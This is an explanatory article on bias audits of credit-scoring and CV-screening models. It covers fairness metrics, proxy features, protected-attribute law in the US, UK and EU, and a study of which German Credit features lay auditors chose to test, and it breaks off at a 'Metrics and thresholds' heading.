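# Protected and unprotected features as sources of bias: why lay people look beyond the legal list

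## Protected attributes, model features and fairness audits

Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to judge who is a good credit risk or which applicants to interview. A fairness audit checks whether such a model treats some groups worse than it should. Most audits compare the model's decisions across groups defined by characteristics listed in anti-discrimination law, such as sex, race and age. People without training in AI often look beyond these characteristics. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 26 such people audited a credit model and picked out features well beyond the legal list. Their choices could reflect confusion about what an audit is for, or they could point to harm that the usual audit cannot find.

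### From features to a decision

A feature is one piece of information about a person that a model takes as input, such as savings or job type. Credit scoring has used the same basic recipe for decades. The lender takes past loans, marks each as good (repaid) or bad, and fits a formula that links the borrowers' features to that result. The usual formula is logistic regression:

$$S = P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

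Here $Y=1$ means a good loan, the $x$'s are the applicant's features, and the $b$'s are the fitted weights. The result $S$ is the estimated chance of repayment. The lender sets a cut-off $s_0$, approves applicants with $S \ge s_0$ ($\hat{Y}=1$), and rejects the rest ($\hat{Y}=0$).

Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, built a scorecard this way from 700 German loans. They first divided each feature into bands and gave each band a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio of its share of all good loans to its share of all bad ones. Borrowers with at least 200 Deutschmarks in their current account, or a salary paid into it for a year, defaulted 10.5% of the time, and their band's weight is about +1.2. Borrowers with no current account defaulted 45.2% of the time, and their band's weight is about −0.7. An applicant's score is little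 more than a weighted sum of these numbers.

CV screening needs an extra first step because a CV is text. The software has to extract features from it, such as years of experience, degrees, earlier job titles, gaps between jobs, or a long string of numbers that a language model computes from the wording. A second stage turns these features into a score, often an estimate of how closely the applicant resembles people the employer hired before, and a recruiter sees only the top of the ranking. Some newer tools merge the two stages and have a language model rate the CV directly against the job advert. The training label is the weak spot because "hired before" records a recruiter's opinion, whereas loan repayment is an observable outcome. A model that predicts the hiring label well will reproduce the recruiter's opinion, including its prejudices.

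### Protected attributes, sensitive features and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, for which the law forbids certain unequal treatment. Auditors also look at a few sensitive features, which the law does not list but which are closely related to attributes it does list. Foreign worker status is the usual example in credit data, because it can reveal race or national origin. Every other input is an unprotected feature, such as whether the applicant has registered a telephone.

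"Proxy" is a statistical term, and a feature can be a proxy whatever its legal label. A proxy carries information about a protected attribute, so a model can reproduce unequal treatment without using the attribute itself. Szepannek and Lübke constructed an extreme case. They removed the real sex column from their data and gave each borrower an invented gender based on the state of their current account. Borrowers with no account or an overdrawn one became men, and those in credit became women, which made current-account status a perfect proxy for gender. A scorecard built without the gender column still favoured women because it gave points for a healthy account.

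In real data, a proxy may not be a single feature. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) searched a German credit dataset for features strongly related to both gender and repayment, the obvious candidates for causing a gender gap. It found none, yet several models trained on the data still failed fairness tests for gender, presumably because a number of weak associations added up. An auditor therefore cannot clear a model just by removing suspicious features from its list of inputs.

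Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, including which features are used, while outcome fairness concerns how decisions affect people or groups. The objection that a bank should not ask about telephones is procedural, whereas the objection that it refuses too many people without telephones is about outcomes. Deleting the gender column resolves the procedural complaint about gender but may leave the outcomes unchanged. Audits mostly measure outcomes, partly because, as Luo and colleagues point out, there are few standard metrics for procedural fairness.

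### An audit as three choices

Luo and colleagues break an outcome audit into three decisions: which features to protect, which metric of unfairness to use, and what threshold of unfairness to tolerate. Researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, and more than 20 are widely used, but auditors often apply the same one to every attribute they test. They often test one protected attribute, typically gender, and perhaps add race or age.

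Three group metrics matter most for what follows. Write $G=w$ for the protected group (say, women) and $G=m$ for the comparison group (men). Demographic parity requires both groups to receive the favourable decision at the same rate. An auditor can express the gap as a difference,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=w) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=m),$$

where zero is perfect, or as a ratio,

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=w)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=m)},$$

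where one is perfect.

Demographic parity ignores whether anyone can repay. Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to people who merit the favourable decision, which in credit means those who really are good risks:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=w, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=m, Y=1)$$

However, the auditor must know $Y$. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the calculation leaves out the applicants it wrongly refused.

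Conditional statistical parity takes a different route. It asks for equal rates only among people who share the same value $l$ of some legitimate feature $L$, meaning a feature that the auditor accepts as a proper ground for the decision:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=w, L=l) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=m, L=l)$$

For credit, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, offered four candidates for $L$: job, savings, length of employment and credit history.

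An example screen from the 2026 study's audit tool shows what conditioning does. The model rated 200 test applicants, and the tool split them by gender and time in employment.

| Time in employment | Men rated good | Women rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Over 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| 1–4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under 1 year or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
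| All | 124 of 145 (86%) | 46 of 55 (84%) |

Overall, women do slightly worse: the difference is about −2 percentage points and the ratio 0.98. Within the bands they do as well as men or better. The overall gap arises because more than half of the men have over four years in work and only about a quarter of the women do. Is the model slightly unfair to women, then, or slightly generous? That depends on whether length of employment is a legitimate ground, and no formula can settle it. (The numbers are also tiny. With 15 women in the top band, one more refusal would move their rate by almost seven points.)

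An auditor has to choose between fairness criteria because a model generally cannot satisfy all of them at once. Szepannek and Lübke cite a known impossibility result. Suppose a model's scores mean the same thing in every group, so that four in five people with a score of 0.8 repay, whichever group they belong to. If the groups repay at different overall rates, the model cannot in general equalise both the approval rate among good payers and the refusal rate among bad ones.

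### The 80% convention

The third choice is the threshold. Auditors usually allow a difference of up to 10 percentage points between groups or require a demographic parity ratio of at least 0.8. The 0.8 threshold comes from hiring.

In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*, which replaced two competing sets of federal guidelines. Under the "four-fifths rule" in these guidelines, if an employer selected any race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies used it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine more closely. Fairness researchers have since applied the rule to credit and other areas, and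 often describe it as the threshold in US law, which overstates its legal status.

Difference and ratio tests can contradict each other because the ratio depends on how common the favourable decision is. Suppose an employer invites 8% of men and 5% of women to interview. The difference of 3 percentage points looks harmless, but the ratio of 0.63 clearly fails. If a bank approves 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of 0.84 passes but the 15-point difference fails.

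In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute against job discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then struck references to them from its own hiring regulations. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC scheduled a rescission of the guidelines' interpretive part for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. It stresses that employers would remain liable under the statute for practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. These changes matter little for credit models, because the guidelines never bound lenders.

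### The flip test and its limits

Group metrics can miss an individual who gets a raw deal, so auditors also use a simpler check. Take one person's record, change a single feature, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. If the decision changes, the model has failed for that person. Luo and colleagues report the share of people whose decision stays the same:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}(x_i, a_i) = \hat{Y}(x_i, a_i')\}$$

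where $a_i$ is the person's real value on the feature under test, $a_i'$ the altered one, and $x_i$ everything else in the record. A score of 100% means that no flip changed any decision.

In the studies of lay auditors, "counterfactual fairness" refers to the flip test's requirement. Strictly, the term refers to a more demanding standard, under which the decision also must not depend on anything the protected attribute has influenced. Szepannek and Lübke distinguish the two and call the flip test's requirement "causal discrimination".

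Their invented-gender data show how much that addition matters. The scorecard has no gender input, so flipping a man to a woman changes nothing and the model scores 100% on the flip test. But in these data, gender determines the state of a person's current account. If the man had been a woman, he would have had money in the account and a better score. The flip test misses this because it changes his gender but keeps his bank balance, a combination that could not occur in these data.

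To ask the fuller question, an auditor needs a causal model, which is a diagram of which features affect which others, with an equation for each link. The auditor first uses the person's actual record to work out what is particular to them and not explained by the diagram, then changes the protected attribute, and finally recomputes every feature downstream of it and the decision. Szepannek and Lübke also give a simple repair for the linear case, which is to predict each feature from the protected attribute and train the credit model only on the part of each feature that the prediction doesn't explain.

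The difficulty is choosing the causal diagram. The artificial data was built so that gender affects bank balance, but in a real population somebody has to decide whether sex affects occupation, whether occupation affects savings, and by how much. Two competent analysts can disagree about this and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The flip test doesn't need a diagram, which probably explains its popularity with tool builders. It is much more informative when a model fails, because failure shows that the model's decision depends directly on the feature.

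### The German Credit data and the features that audits leave out

Much of the research on these questions uses one small dataset, German Credit. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces it to a regional bank in southern Germany. It entered a public repository in 1994. It holds 1,000 applicants, each with 20 features (13 categorical and 7 numerical) and a label of good or bad credit. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports 2.33 good labels for every bad one. Szepannek and Lübke put the share of bad loans at around 5% in the bank's original data, compared with 30% in the public file. Researchers usually decode the file as 690 men and 310 women, but the coding of sex and several other columns contains errors.

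Audits of this dataset tend to test the same three features.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Usually tested | Age, gender, foreign worker status |
| Loan terms | Duration, amount, purpose, instalment as a share of disposable income |
| Finances | Current account, savings, credit history, existing credits at the bank, other instalment plans, property, other debtors or guarantors |
| Personal circumstances | Job, time in employment, housing, time at present address, dependents, telephone |

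Luo and colleagues tested all three in their 2025 study. Many papers test fewer, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still uses gender alone. The other 17 inputs can raise or lower a person's score, but auditors rarely examine them except as possible proxies or as legitimate features to hold constant.

Credit decisions often depend on those 17 features. Szepannek and Lübke deliberately excluded sex and foreign worker status from their scorecard. Age was available, but the statistical procedure used to select the inputs left it out. The five features it kept were current-account status, credit history, loan duration, loan purpose and savings, none of which is on the usual audit list. A credit model is meant to produce some gaps on these features, since a lender wants to treat people with a record of missed payments differently from people without one. This justification is much less obvious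 for the purpose of the loan or whether the applicant has a telephone.

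## Which features the law protects, and which it restricts by other means

US law restricts how consumer lenders use telephone data, although having a telephone is not a protected attribute. The German Credit data record whether a telephone is registered in the customer's name. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of consumer lending, bars lenders from considering almost the same feature, whether a telephone is listed in the applicant's name. Lenders may still consider whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home. The distinction probably exists because phone companies tended to list a married couple's line under the husband's name.

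A feature can therefore be legally suspect without appearing on any list of protected attributes. Protection can also vary by country and by type of decision, so the same feature may be protected in credit but not in employment.

### The lists for credit and for hiring

The main federal statute on credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). Its implementing rules, Regulation B (published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), protect race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. They also protect two features that are not personal traits in the usual sense: receiving income from public assistance and having exercised one's rights under consumer credit law. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which adds disability and family status.

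In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 or over, so federal law allows an employer to turn down a 25-year-old for being too young. Federal law also doesn't protect marital status when someone applies for a job, although it does when they apply for a credit card.

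The UK uses a single list for both. The Equality Act 2010 names nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. All nine apply at work, and all except marriage and civil partnership apply to services such as lending. (Northern Ireland has separate legislation.)

EU law grew one directive at a time, and its coverage is uneven. The equality directives cover race, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment, but only race and sex in the supply of goods and services. For years, therefore, these directives did not forbid a bank to refuse a loan because of the customer's religion, although many member states did. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a much longer list, which includes "social origin" and "property".

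| Feature | US federal law | UK Equality Act | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Absent | Absent | Absent, though "social origin" in the Charter may overlap |
| Income | Amount absent; public-assistance income protected in credit | Absent | Absent from the equality directives; the Charter lists "property" |
| Education | Absent | Absent | Absent, though "social origin" may overlap |
| Postcode | Absent | Absent | "Place of residence" protected in consumer credit |
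| Loan terms | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The law sometimes allows a model to use a protected feature. Regulation B lets a US lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as the most favoured younger group, so the lender can lawfully deduct points from a 25-year-old because of their age. The UK has a similar exception for financial services, provided any risk assessment using age relies on relevant information from a reasonable source.

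US law gives even less protection to foreign worker status, another of the three features that auditors usually test on the German data. The CFPB rules let lenders consider immigration status, and refusing someone because they are not a US citizen does not automatically count as national-origin discrimination. US credit law therefore handles age, gender and foreign worker status quite differently, although an audit of all three treats them as equivalent.

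### Closed and open lists

Most of these lists are closed, which means a court can interpret the grounds on them but cannot add new ones. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2014 in the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who believed his employer had dismissed him for being obese. The court held that the employment directive does not prohibit discrimination based on obesity as such. Kaltoft could succeed only if his obesity limited him enough to count as a disability, which was on the list.

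An open list gives examples and leaves room for more. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race, property or birth, and ends with the words "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights has read that phrase broadly. It accepted place of residence as a status in *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010), and being a prisoner serving a sentence of a particular length in *Clift v United Kingdom* (2010). By the same reasoning, occupation could plausibly qualify.

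Someone refused a loan because of their occupation would still get little help from Article 14, which applies only where the facts fall within the scope of another Convention right, such as the right to property or family life. Convention cases are also brought against states, not banks. Recognition of a status does not decide the case, because a state can still justify the difference in treatment. Carson lost even though the court recognised her status.

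Article 21 of the Charter also uses the words "any ground such as". It mainly binds EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law, but the new Consumer Credit Directive extends it to private lending. Article 6 of the directive, in the Council of the European Union's text, requires member states to ensure that loan conditions do not discriminate against legal residents of the EU based on nationality, place of residence or "any ground as referred to in Article 21". A lender may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

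How far this protection extends is uncertain. On a broad reading, almost any feature could be a forbidden ground, and the main dispute would be whether its use was justified. A narrower reading would cover only the grounds that Article 21 names, which still include property and social origin. "Place of residence" is also ambiguous. EU legislators have long worried about lenders turning away customers from other member states, but the wording does not limit the phrase to countries, so it could also cover penalising people for living in a particular postcode. Article 6 began to apply only in November 2026, so courts have not had time to settle these questions.

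A few jurisdictions list economic disadvantage explicitly:

- New Brunswick, in Canada, protects "social condition". Its definition covers people in a recognisable group that suffers disadvantage because of "source of income, occupation or level of education". A cleaner could use this ground against a model that penalises cleaners, but a surgeon probably couldn't.
- Quebec also lists "social condition", without defining it in the statute. Its courts have applied the term to people on welfare.
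- France added place of residence to its list in 2014, particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation in 2016, and the location of their bank account in 2017. Refusing someone a good or service on a listed ground is a criminal offence.
- South Africa's equality statute of 2000 binds private parties and has an open list. A claimant can establish a new ground by showing that discrimination on it perpetuates systemic disadvantage, undermines dignity or seriously affects equal enjoyment of rights.

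None of these laws bars a lender from considering income. France, for instance, protects economic vulnerability, but a bank there can still refuse a loan that the applicant plainly cannot afford.

Courts can also exclude economic criteria from a list that looks open. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids arbitrary discrimination by businesses, and judges had extended it to several characteristics missing from its text. But in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), the state's Supreme Court refused to extend it to economic status and ruled for a landlord who accepted only tenants earning at least three times the rent. An auditor therefore cannot always tell from a list's wording whether a court will protect people with low incomes.

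### How an unprotected feature becomes unlawful

Even under a closed list, someone can challenge the use of an unprotected feature because of its effect on a protected group. The term for this is indirect discrimination in the UK and EU, and disparate impact in the US.

Suppose that, of the 200 applicants in the earlier table of men and women by time in employment, the lender approved only those with over four years in work. The rule does not mention sex, and the lender applies it to everyone. A claim must start by identifying a neutral rule or practice like this one. A model's use of a feature can count as one, although an outsider may struggle to find out that the model uses it.

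The claimant must then show that the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Of the 145 men, 81 would pass (56%), but only 15 of the 55 women would (27%). The women's pass rate is 0.49 times the men's, far below four-fifths. UK and EU law do not set a fixed figure, and a court would want data on more than 55 women before drawing conclusions about the lender's customers in general.

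Now the lender has to justify the rule. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about how strong the evidence is that time in work predicts repayment, and whether the lender could achieve the same aim with less harm. A one-year minimum would let through 84% of the men and 64% of the women, a ratio of 0.76. If it screened out nearly as many bad loans, the four-year rule would be hard to defend. In the UK and EU the lender must show that its rule is proportionate. Under Title VII the employer must show that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

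The US Supreme Court applied this test to education in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case in which it first recognised disparate impact under Title VII. A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma for its better jobs. Census figures for the state showed that 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company could not show that the diploma was related to performance in those jobs, so the Court ruled the requirement unlawful. Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991.

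Treating people differently by location can also be challenged as race discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at about eye level elsewhere. The complainant, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma, but the court held that she could rely on the race directive because the measure disadvantaged her in the same way as the Roma. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but doubted that the company could justify the practice.

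The UK adopted a similar rule in 2024, so a man with a short work history could in principle challenge the four-year rule alongside the women it disadvantages. But the rule being challenged must still disadvantage a protected group. If a model penalises delivery drivers, and their mix of sex, race, age and other protected characteristics is similar to that of other applicants, they can't use this test to challenge the penalty, however arbitrary it is.

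The law can treat a feature more strictly when it matches a protected attribute exactly. A council in Eastleigh, England, gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords ruled in 1990 that this was direct sex discrimination, which the council could not justify by its good intentions. The invented gender in Szepannek and Lübke's data exactly matches the state of a person's current account, and would raise the same issue in real life. Most proxies match a protected attribute much less closely and fall under the indirect test.

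### US credit rules in late 2026

In US credit law, indirect restrictions on unprotected features have narrowed sharply. Regulation B used to refer to an "effects test". Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that this test applied to lending practices that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed protected groups, and that the regulation attributed the test to the intent of Congress.

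President Trump's executive order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as they lawfully could. That November, the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B and received about 64,500 comments. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), most opposed the changes, and the bureau adopted them as proposed. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 22 April and took effect on 21 July.

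The amended regulation states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. It still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. This is much narrower than the statistical meaning of "proxy". Suppose a model takes points off for certain occupations that Black applicants hold more often. The old regulation might have required the lender to justify the penalty, but a regulator would now need evidence that the lender chose or used occupation in order to treat Black applicants differently. Such evidence will rarely exist if a machine-learning system selected the feature because it predicted default.

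Venable notes that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed grounds but does not explicitly mention effects. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on language in that statute that ECOA lacks. Defenders of the effects test point to congressional committee reports from the 1970s that endorsed it. The Supreme Court has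 never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in federal court on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) describes it from the plaintiffs' side in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360 also covers it in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may keep some protection for the period before the ruling, because ECOA shields anyone who relied in good faith on an official rule that a court later strikes down.

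Other laws still cover some of the same conduct. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. A lender with customers in several states may therefore have to justify a feature in some states but not in others. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

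In hiring, the test is part of Title VII itself, so an agency cannot remove it by rewriting a regulation.

### Restricting an input by name or by relevance

The telephone rule is one of several restrictions on particular inputs. Under Regulation B, lenders also may not discount income because it comes from part-time work, or use statistics about how likely a category of people is to have children. Both rules are plainly meant to protect women, but they cover everyone, so a man with a part-time job can rely on the first without proving anything about sex.

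Some of these rules restrict features that predict something real but that legislators consider inappropriate for a particular decision. Lenders normally use credit history to decide on loans, but several US states and cities restrict its use in hiring. Washington State did so in 2007 and New York City in 2015, and New York State's ban took effect in April 2026. The city's law exempts some jobs, including police officers and staff with authority over $10,000 or more of other people's money.

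A New York regulation adopted in 2017 also bars car insurers from using a driver's occupation or level of education to set rates unless they satisfy the state's financial regulator that the resulting rates are not unfairly discriminatory. The burden is on the insurer from the start, so drivers do not have to show that the feature disadvantages women or a racial minority, which they would have to do under a disparate-impact test.

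California went further with a ballot measure in 1988. Car insurers there must give most weight to a driver's safety record, then to annual mileage, then to years of driving experience. They can use other factors only if the state's insurance commissioner has approved them as substantially related to the risk of loss. Unlike a ban on named features, a relevance rule like this one covers new features before anyone complains about them.

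The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), takes the relevance approach to lending. Article 18 requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the loan. The directive covers most consumer loans but generally not mortgages. It gave member states until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and until 20 November 2026 to apply them.

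A lender may not use any information from social networks, or any of the special categories of data in EU data protection law, such as health, ethnic origin and religious belief. It also may not base the assessment on credit history alone.

This test gives different results from a discrimination list when applied to the German Credit features. Savings, existing debts and housing costs clearly pass. Loan duration also passes, and it helps determine how much other information the lender may collect. Occupation probably passes if it helps predict future earnings. A registered telephone and time at the present address are hard to describe as financial or economic circumstances, although a lender might argue that either indicates stability. The directive has no list of approved features to settle such arguments.

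Since 2010, Germany's data protection act has barred companies from calculating a credit score from address data alone and required them to inform people before using address data in a score at all. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice doubted whether the section containing these rules is compatible with EU data protection law.

Applicants can enforce a relevance rule only if they know what the model used. Article 18 gives them the right to receive a clear explanation of an automated assessment, express their own view, and have the lender review the decision. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2025 judgment that recognised a similar right to an explanation. An Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract because of a poor score from Dun & Bradstreet, which cited trade secrets when she asked how it had calculated the score. The Court of Justice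 held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that trade secrecy was not an absolute defence. Bauer and colleagues also warn that complex models are difficult to explain in a way that consumers can use. When hundreds of inputs interact, even an honest explanation may not reveal which one changed the outcome.

### Who has to audit, and for which groups

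A ban on discrimination gives a company a reason to audit its model but seldom requires one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is an exception. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees being considered for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before its use and publish a summary of the results.

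The auditor must compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women with white men. The demographic parity ratio compares each group with the best-performing group. If the tool gives scores, a score above the median counts as the favourable decision. The city sets no minimum ratio. It doesn't require tests for age or disability, which are protected in employment, or for unprotected features such as gaps between jobs or the university a candidate attended. But employers must tell candidates which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

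The EU's AI Act will impose a broader but vaguer duty. It classes software for recruitment and for consumer credit scoring as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* will require developers of such systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit tools.

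The article doesn't specify which groups to compare or which metric or threshold to use. Its reference to prohibited discrimination points to the legal lists of protected features, but its separate reference to fundamental rights may lead auditors to consider features beyond those lists, because the Charter's wording is open. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for Europe's national equality bodies, identifies both ambiguous thresholds and discrimination against "new, unprotected groups" as open challenges.

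US lenders have no comparable federal duty to audit for bias. They used to have a strong incentive to do so, because an audit could warn them of disparate-impact liability, but the change to Regulation B has weakened that incentive. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required lenders since July 2023 to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. These groups include vulnerable customers, and the regulator counts low financial resilience as a source of vulnerability, so the duty covers some people whom the Equality Act's list leaves out.

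Data protection law makes some protected attributes harder to test than unprotected features. To compare ethnic groups, an auditor needs data on people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. *Article 4a*, a new provision of the EU's AI Act, lets developers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, extends this permission to companies that use these systems and to other kinds of AI, subject to the same safeguards. A lender needs no such permission to test occupation, loan purpose or loan duration, which it already has on file.

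## Studies in which lay people audit a credit model

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu have run several studies in which members of the public decided what to check in a working credit model. These studies bear on whether people scored by credit models would want features such as occupation and loan purpose tested for bias.

### How the audit study worked

For the 2026 study, Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people through social media and university channels. None had trained or worked in AI, although three of those included in the analysis worked in computing. Each person spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a dashboard that showed 200 applicants from the German Credit data, with their features, real credit labels and the model's predictions. The model was a logistic regression that predicted the correct label for 76% of these applicants.

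The dashboard also included an explanation of what a protected feature is and showed how heavily the model weighted each of its 20 inputs. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would have rated them, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them.

Participants first ticked the features they considered crucial for assessing fairness and dragged them into order of priority. They then picked a metric for each feature, or made one up, and said how much unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. At the end they could reorder the list. They thought aloud throughout, and the researchers later sorted their remarks into categories of reasons.

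The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The other four cared about which information a bank should use to judge whether someone can afford a loan, and did not want to compare outcomes between groups. The researchers set their answers aside as a different kind of fairness judgment.

### Which features they chose

Together, the 26 participants chose 19 of the 20 features, all but the loan amount. Each participant picked between one and eleven features, with an average of 6.15.

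| Feature | Chosen by (of 26) | Ranked in top three by |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | 18 |
| Foreign worker | 21 | 11 |
| Age | 20 | 13 |
| Telephone | 15 | 8 |
| Dependents | 12 | 4 |
| Loan purpose | 10 | 8 |
| Time at present address | 10 | 3 |
| Job | 9 | 2 |
| Loan duration | 6 | 0 |
| Housing | 6 | 0 |

Luo and colleagues give totals for telephone, dependents, purpose and the three features that auditors usually test. The other totals come from recounting the participants' individual lists. Those lists add up to 159 choices, but the reported average implies 160, so one recounted total may be one too low. Below housing, the totals fall from five people each for time in employment and property to one for existing credits at the bank.

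About four in five participants chose each of gender, foreign worker status and age, while each unprotected feature was chosen by fewer than six people on average. So most participants agreed with the usual audit list but thought it was too short. Unprotected features made up 61% of all choices, and eight people put one first. Four of them put the telephone first, and the others put job, dependents, credit history and other instalment plans.

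According to the paper, 25 of the 26 participants chose both protected and unprotected features, and the other chose only age. That figure treats foreign worker status as protected. If only gender and age count as protected, it falls to 23, because two people listed neither.

The results for occupation and loan duration are weaker than those for the telephone. Nine people chose occupation, and only one of them ranked it first. Six chose loan duration and none ranked it higher than sixth, which is weak evidence that people see it as a serious source of bias.

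### Why they chose them

The reasons help explain what participants thought the list was for. The table gives the most common reasons, each with an example of a feature someone applied it to.

| Reason | People (of 26) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant to repaying a loan | 16 | Age |
| Protected groups deserve equal treatment | 14 | Time at present address |
| Discriminates against inherent traits or social labels | 12 | Gender |
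| Does not capture relevant information | 9 | Telephone |
| Prejudges people's choices | 8 | Loan purpose |
| Cannot show whether someone is able to repay | 8 | Age |
| Does not fully capture a person's situation | 7 | Time at present address |
| A stable income matters more | 6 | Dependents |

Participants most often objected that a feature was irrelevant. One called the telephone question nonsense, and another said that age should not matter as long as the applicant could pay the loan back. The participant who explained the objection to loan purpose thought a lender should not rank one person's plans above another's, but did not dispute that purpose might predict repayment. Another complaint was that time at the present address reveals little about people who have just moved to a new city.

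None of these objections depends on a link with sex, race or age. Someone who thinks the telephone is irrelevant would presumably still object if men and women registered telephones at the same rate. Indirect discrimination law would not help in that case.

One participant did make a proxy argument, comparing time at the present address to foreign worker status and saying that judging people on it would discriminate against immigrants. But this person took the feature to mean time spent in the country, when it records time in the current home, which can be short even for someone who has always lived in the same town.

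The figures are counts of people rather than features, so they do not show how many of the 16 who mentioned irrelevance were thinking of the telephone and how many of gender. One person could also give several reasons. Some of the categories are hard to separate, because a feature that cannot show whether someone can repay is presumably also irrelevant to repayment.

Ten people changed their lists at the end. One replaced credit history with age, explaining that credit history matters to the decision and age does not. This makes sense if the list is meant for features that should have no influence. A strong predictor of repayment would then rank near the bottom or be left off, which fits the low totals for savings and credit history (three people each). The other nine only reordered their lists. Five of them moved an unprotected feature up, and three moved a protected or sensitive one up.

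### Metrics and thresholds

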